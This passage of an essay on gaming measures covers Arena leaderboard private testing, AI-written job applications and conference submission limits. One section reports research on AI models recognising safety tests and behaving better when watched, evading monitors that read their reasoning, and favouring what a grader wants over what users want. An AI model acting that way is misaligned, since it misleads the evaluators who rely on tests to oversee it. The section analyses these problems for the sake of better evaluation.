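Private testing also gives developers data from Arena's contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. The researchers also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks, as we would expect from gaming.

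Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specially on Arena data, so the size of the gain on Arena itself is uncertain.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. According to the table above, that limit would reduce the largest average gain from luck from 22 points to 9, which would also narrow the differences between companies. Arena instead promised to state clearly that every company may test several versions. It also promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.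 A large company can still make more use of this permission than a university can, because it has many more versions to test.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Submitting copies of a model would still give a developer an advantage even if every score were published. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied developers who release all of their entries publicly but care only about the highest-scoring one. Each copy gives the developer another chance at the top score. If ten developers have equally good models and submit one each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

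Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026, treating those scores as the models' true quality. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. Copies helped most in categories with few votes per pair of models, where luck affects scores more, and for models with many close rivals.

Their remedy, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, makes each developer list its own models from best to worst, and no model may score higher than one its developer listed above it. For the two identical models that scored 1052 and 1069, the developer's best score under the present rules is always 1069. Under the new rule, it is 1069 only if the developer listed the higher-scoring copy first. Otherwise, the rule cuts that copy's score to 1052. The developer cannot know in advance which copy will score higher, so its best score averages 1060.5, the same as with one copy.

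Arena would not need to detect copies of a model, which a developer could disguise with tiny changes. Hays and colleagues prove that the largest error in the scores cannot increase if developers rank their models correctly.

Developers may not always want to rank their own models correctly. For example, a company with a strong private model and a slightly weaker open one may mainly want to win the category for open models. If it lists the private model first, an unluckily low score for that model would pull down the open one too. Applying the rule separately within each category solves this. A company may also be unsure which of its models is better, so another version of the rule ignores the company's ordering of two models once the votes clearly separate them.

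You-Rank-We-Rank nearly eliminates what any developer gains by submitting copies of its model, whether it submits two or twenty. It does not correct the high score of a model tuned to please voters, because that score does not come from luck.

### Safety tests that models recognise

Developers and governments also test whether models behave safely, for example whether they deceive users or sabotage work. These tests are meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the improvement is gaming in the sense used here, even if nobody intended it.

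Suppose two models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, and never mistake ordinary use for a test.

| | Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | None | 6% | 6% |
| Model B | Two-thirds | 4% | 12% |

Model B looks safer than Model A but misbehaves twice as often. If both models recognised two-thirds of the tests and the tester knew it, she could multiply each result by three and rank them correctly. The ranking is wrong because the models differ in their ability to recognise tests, which she cannot measure well.

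Models' ability to recognise tests is changing as they improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model behaves worse in ordinary use. But if a new model gets the same safety results as an older one and recognises more tests, its results are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them. Testers also rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it has recognised a test, so they may underestimate how many more tests the new model recognises.

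Models may differ in motive as well as skill. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Because all the versions came from the same run, differences between model families cannot explain the trend. The experiment covers only one run and implanted beliefs, so it does not show how common the tendency is in released models. It does suggest that training can increase gaming ability itself, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's result higher stakes only give people more reason to use the ability they have.

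Fresh questions and private test sets help little here, since a model can recognise a test that it has never seen. Testers can make tests more like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects records of models doing real work and compares how often models suspect a test there and in tests. It separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings, such as an artificial-looking computer system. A dangerous-sounding task may also make a model suspicious in real use, in which case the test still represents real use reasonably well, but clues that exist only in the test distort the result.

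Removing those clues should lower recognition on average, but it may not make models' recognition rates more equal. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 12% of ordinary tasks but never in a test they recognise. If they recognise 90% and 80% of a crude set of tests, they misbehave in 1.2% and 2.4% of them, so both look much too safe by similar amounts. In a more realistic set, they recognise 60% and 10%, because the more perceptive model is better at noticing the clues that remain, and they misbehave in 4.8% and 10.8% of the tests. Both results are closer to the true 12%, but the gap between them has grown from 1.2 to 6 percentage points, even though the models behave equally badly in ordinary use.

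## Job applications and research papers written with AI

AI developers differ greatly in how well they can prepare for a benchmark, but almost anyone can get a chatbot to write a good cover letter in seconds. Scores become less informative when people differ in their ability to game them, so a tool that makes gaming easy for everyone sometimes helps employers. But if the tool does the applicant's work for her, her letter reveals little about her.

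### Polishing a letter or replacing it

Suppose an employer scores cover letters to judge applicants' ability to do a job. Ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, so its variance is 100. Before AI, half of the applicants have a friend or a paid editor whose help adds 20 points, so help also has a variance of 100. Luck in how the employer reads a letter adds a variance of 25. If help and luck are unrelated to ability, informativeness is 100/225, or 0.44.

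An AI tool that polishes writing then becomes available. It adds 20 points to the letters of applicants who had no help and 4 points to the rest. Average gaming rises from 10 points to 22, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 20 points to 4, and informativeness rises to 0.78. If only the applicants who already had help use the tool, perhaps because it costs money, the gap grows to 24 points and informativeness falls to 0.37.

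A tool that writes the letter has a different effect, because it shrinks the differences between applicants' scores. Suppose nine-tenths of each score comes from AI text of the same standard for everyone, and one-tenth from what the applicant would have written herself. Ten extra points of ability then raise the score by only one point, so luck matters far more than ability, and informativeness drops to 0.04. Without luck, the employer could recover ability exactly by multiplying the differences between scores by ten, unless AI wrote the whole letter, in which case every applicant would have the same score.

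Letters can also start to differ again because some people are better at instructing the AI. In the last row of the table, this skill has a standard deviation of 14 points and is unrelated to ability. Scores vary almost as much as they did before AI, but nearly all of the variation is useless to the employer.

| What the AI does | Variance from ability | Variance from help or skill with AI | Variance from luck | Informativeness |
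|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0.44 |
| Polishes everyone's letters | 100 | 4 | 25 | 0.78 |
| Polishes only letters that already had help | 100 | 144 | 25 | 0.37 |
| Writes nine-tenths of every letter | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0.04 |
| Writes nine-tenths, but skill with AI varies | 1 | 196 | 25 | 0.005 |

### What a tailored letter was worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a few lines of text. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, including almost two years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

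Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter got no points on those questions if it was almost a copy of another by the same worker. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and her application, leaving out times under four seconds or over twelve minutes. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

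Even so little effort was informative. The same worker wrote better-tailored letters when she spent longer on them, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers saw the letter but not the time spent on it. A letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less, when the average price was $149.

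Workers presumably tailored their letters only to get hired, so nearly all of the tailoring was gaming. It was informative because, Galdin and Silbert argue, abler workers found it easier, just as abler workers find education easier in Spence's model.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of the same improvement had fallen to $14.85. When workers used the website's own AI writing tool, the letters they spent longer on were less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star ratings, although time spent on the letter still did. The later ratings cover only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link between tailoring and ratings as strong as the earlier one.

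The standard deviation of the letters' tailoring scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6 points, partly because only some workers used AI. Letters from the website's tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 7.5 for all letters in the later period. The market therefore resembled the last row of the table more than the row above it.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, then used it to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from cover letters. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to win jobs on price alone. Wages fall by 5%, which leaves employers slightly better off despite the worse hires.

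The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, since real employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. It also depends heavily on the underlying theory, which the model uses to estimate ability from the effort workers put into their applications, so an excellent programmer who always rushed her letters would look less able than she was. The model estimates a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability, so letters explained about 30% of the variance in ability, while reputation and the other characteristics visible to employers explained about 3%.

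### Employers turn to reputation

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com launched its writing tool in April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. They measured tailoring more simply, by counting the important words a cover letter shared with the job post.

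Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially those of workers who had tailored badly before. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average gained only about half as much as the average worker. The gap between workers' letters on Freelancer.com had been useful to employers, so narrowing it removed information. In the example above, narrowing the gap made letters more informative because the gap came from help unrelated to ability.

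Employers adjusted quickly. The link between tailoring and *callbacks* (when an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 51% among employers who had hired before and by 29% among those who had not. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the site strengthened by 22%.

Even for letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers may have recognised some AI text, but they could not reliably tell which letters workers had written themselves. Workers who still read the job post carefully and wrote their own letters got less credit for it because others had stopped doing so.

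Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled, in contrast to the simulation. The two results are compatible because the tool wrote only 17% of letters after its launch, employers could still rely on reputation, and the data end after five months. Wages and the share of jobs filled could also have stayed the same even if different workers were hired. Newcomers have no reputation to show, and in Galdin and Silbert's data the share of applications from workers without a previous job on the site rose from 12.5% to 20.7%.

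Skill with the tool may have become a weak signal of its own. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of generating them, but those who had written better letters before tended to edit for longer. When the same worker spent about three more minutes editing, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. This doesn't prove that editing works, because she may take more trouble over jobs that suit her. Even then, an employer could learn something useful from a carefully edited letter.

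### People who write badly but work well

A good programmer may write poor English. If employers hold her mistakes against her, a tool that corrects them removes noise, as in the second row of the table. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. If clean writing were an important sign of ability, we would expect those employers to have been disappointed.

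The Freelancer.com data also support this. Galdin and Silbert split their measure into two parts, one for tailoring and the other for clear English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant skills and experience. Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not detectably for the other part. So a spelling checker probably does employers little harm, while a tool that reads the job post for the applicant removes the evidence employers were using.

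Applicants who write badly may gain less from AI than they hope. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not bring more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. In the working-paper version by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, AI also reduced grammatical errors but used longer words, which made the text harder to read. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

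In other experiments, Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright found that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School. This is much smaller than the 52% fall on Freelancer.com, but the two figures measure different things. An employer with other evidence can halve the weight it gives to letters without making much worse decisions.

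### More papers than people can read

People also write more when writing takes less effort. The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, although AI may not be the only reason. Employers seriously considered only slightly more of them, about 17 instead of 12. Galdin said in an interview for Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, which is why any information beyond the price is so valuable to them.

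Scientific conferences have the same problem. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has 1,665 submissions on its public list for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

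It is less obvious that these authors are gaming anything. A correct proof of an important theorem is just as correct if AI found it, so for a reader who wants the theorem, AI improves the paper's actual quality. But a paper also used to be good evidence that its authors understood the problem. STOC's committee says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. This matters to a conference where people come to learn from the speakers.

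The committee limited each author to five submissions. This can keep reviewers' judgements more accurate by leaving more time for each paper, although it provides no new evidence about a paper. Suppose the quality of papers has a variance of 100 and, when reviewers have 800 papers to read, luck adds a variance of 25 to their judgements. Informativeness is then 0.80. If the same reviewers divide the same hours among 1,665 papers, and the variance of luck is inversely proportional to the time per paper, that variance rises to 52 and informativeness falls to 0.66.

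A limit can also make authors choose which papers to submit. Suppose someone has 20 AI-assisted drafts, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can submit five. If she understands them well enough to pick the best five, their average quality will be about 88. If she doesn't, her picks will be no better than random, with an average of 50. The limit therefore makes submission a better sign of quality for prolific experts, but not for authors who can't judge their own drafts.

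Submissions still doubled under the new rules, and slightly exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. A limit of five papers per person does little when many people each submit one.

### A talk that AI may not give

STOC's video requirement makes authors provide new evidence. Each submission must include a 20- to 30-minute video talk by at least one author, who must be visible on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for the slides and editing but not for presenting. The committee treated a paper without a video as withdrawn.

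An author who understands her proof can record such a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to study the proof until she does. This difference disappears if she can read out a script written by AI. A recording does little to prevent this because nobody can interrupt with a question, and the committee was worried about speakers who cannot answer basic questions. A short live interview would be harder to game, but organising one for each of 1,665 papers would take much more work.

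Videos also reward people who are good at talking. Under the instructions, reviewers should ignore production quality, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. An author who is nervous or struggles with spoken English may understand her proof and still give a poor talk. Skill at presenting would muddle the new signal, as access to an editor muddled cover letters.

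Reviewers do not have to watch the videos. If every video lasted 25 minutes and one committee member watched each, the 99 members would spend about seven hours apiece. But authors cannot know whether a reviewer will open theirs, so the requirement may still discourage people who could not explain their own paper.

STOC also requires authors to put their names on submissions, which it makes public. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make conflicts of interest easier to avoid. But a name also reveals an author's track record, which AI cannot produce in a few seconds. Reviewers may rely more on track records as papers become harder to judge, just as employers relied on reputation, and newcomers would again be at a disadvantage.

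STOC's *Call for Papers* also asks authors to disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers can rarely check these disclosures. If reviewers thought less of AI-assisted papers, authors who honestly disclosed their use would be at a disadvantage, and reviewers' judgments would partly reflect how honest each author was. STOC reduces this problem by allowing everyone to use AI, which gives authors less reason to hide it.

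### Two papers a month

Submissions to arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before journal review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 per 100 submissions. On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced a limit based purely on volume, allowing each submitter two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the rule as a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation.

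A monthly limit on papers per person does little to reduce the total if most people submit only one. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper in a month, 3,000 submit two and 1,000 submit four, for a total of 40,000. A limit of two removes 2,000 papers. If the number of people submitting one paper then grows by a tenth, the total rises to 41,000.

Research teams can also get around the rule. The science blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the rule applies to whoever submits a paper, not all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

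Avasthi (2026), who disclosed that an AI model organised her complaints into a first draft, objects that arXiv based its limit of two papers a month on how much its volunteers can handle, not on how much science people are doing. A researcher who uses AI to run and analyse experiments overnight may have more good papers than that. The limit treats that researcher the same as someone who posts whatever a chatbot produces, so it does not help readers tell the two apart.

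The limit of two submissions has a small sorting effect because rejected submissions count towards it. This gives a researcher with several good papers a reason not to submit a bad one, but it doesn't deter someone with nothing better to submit.
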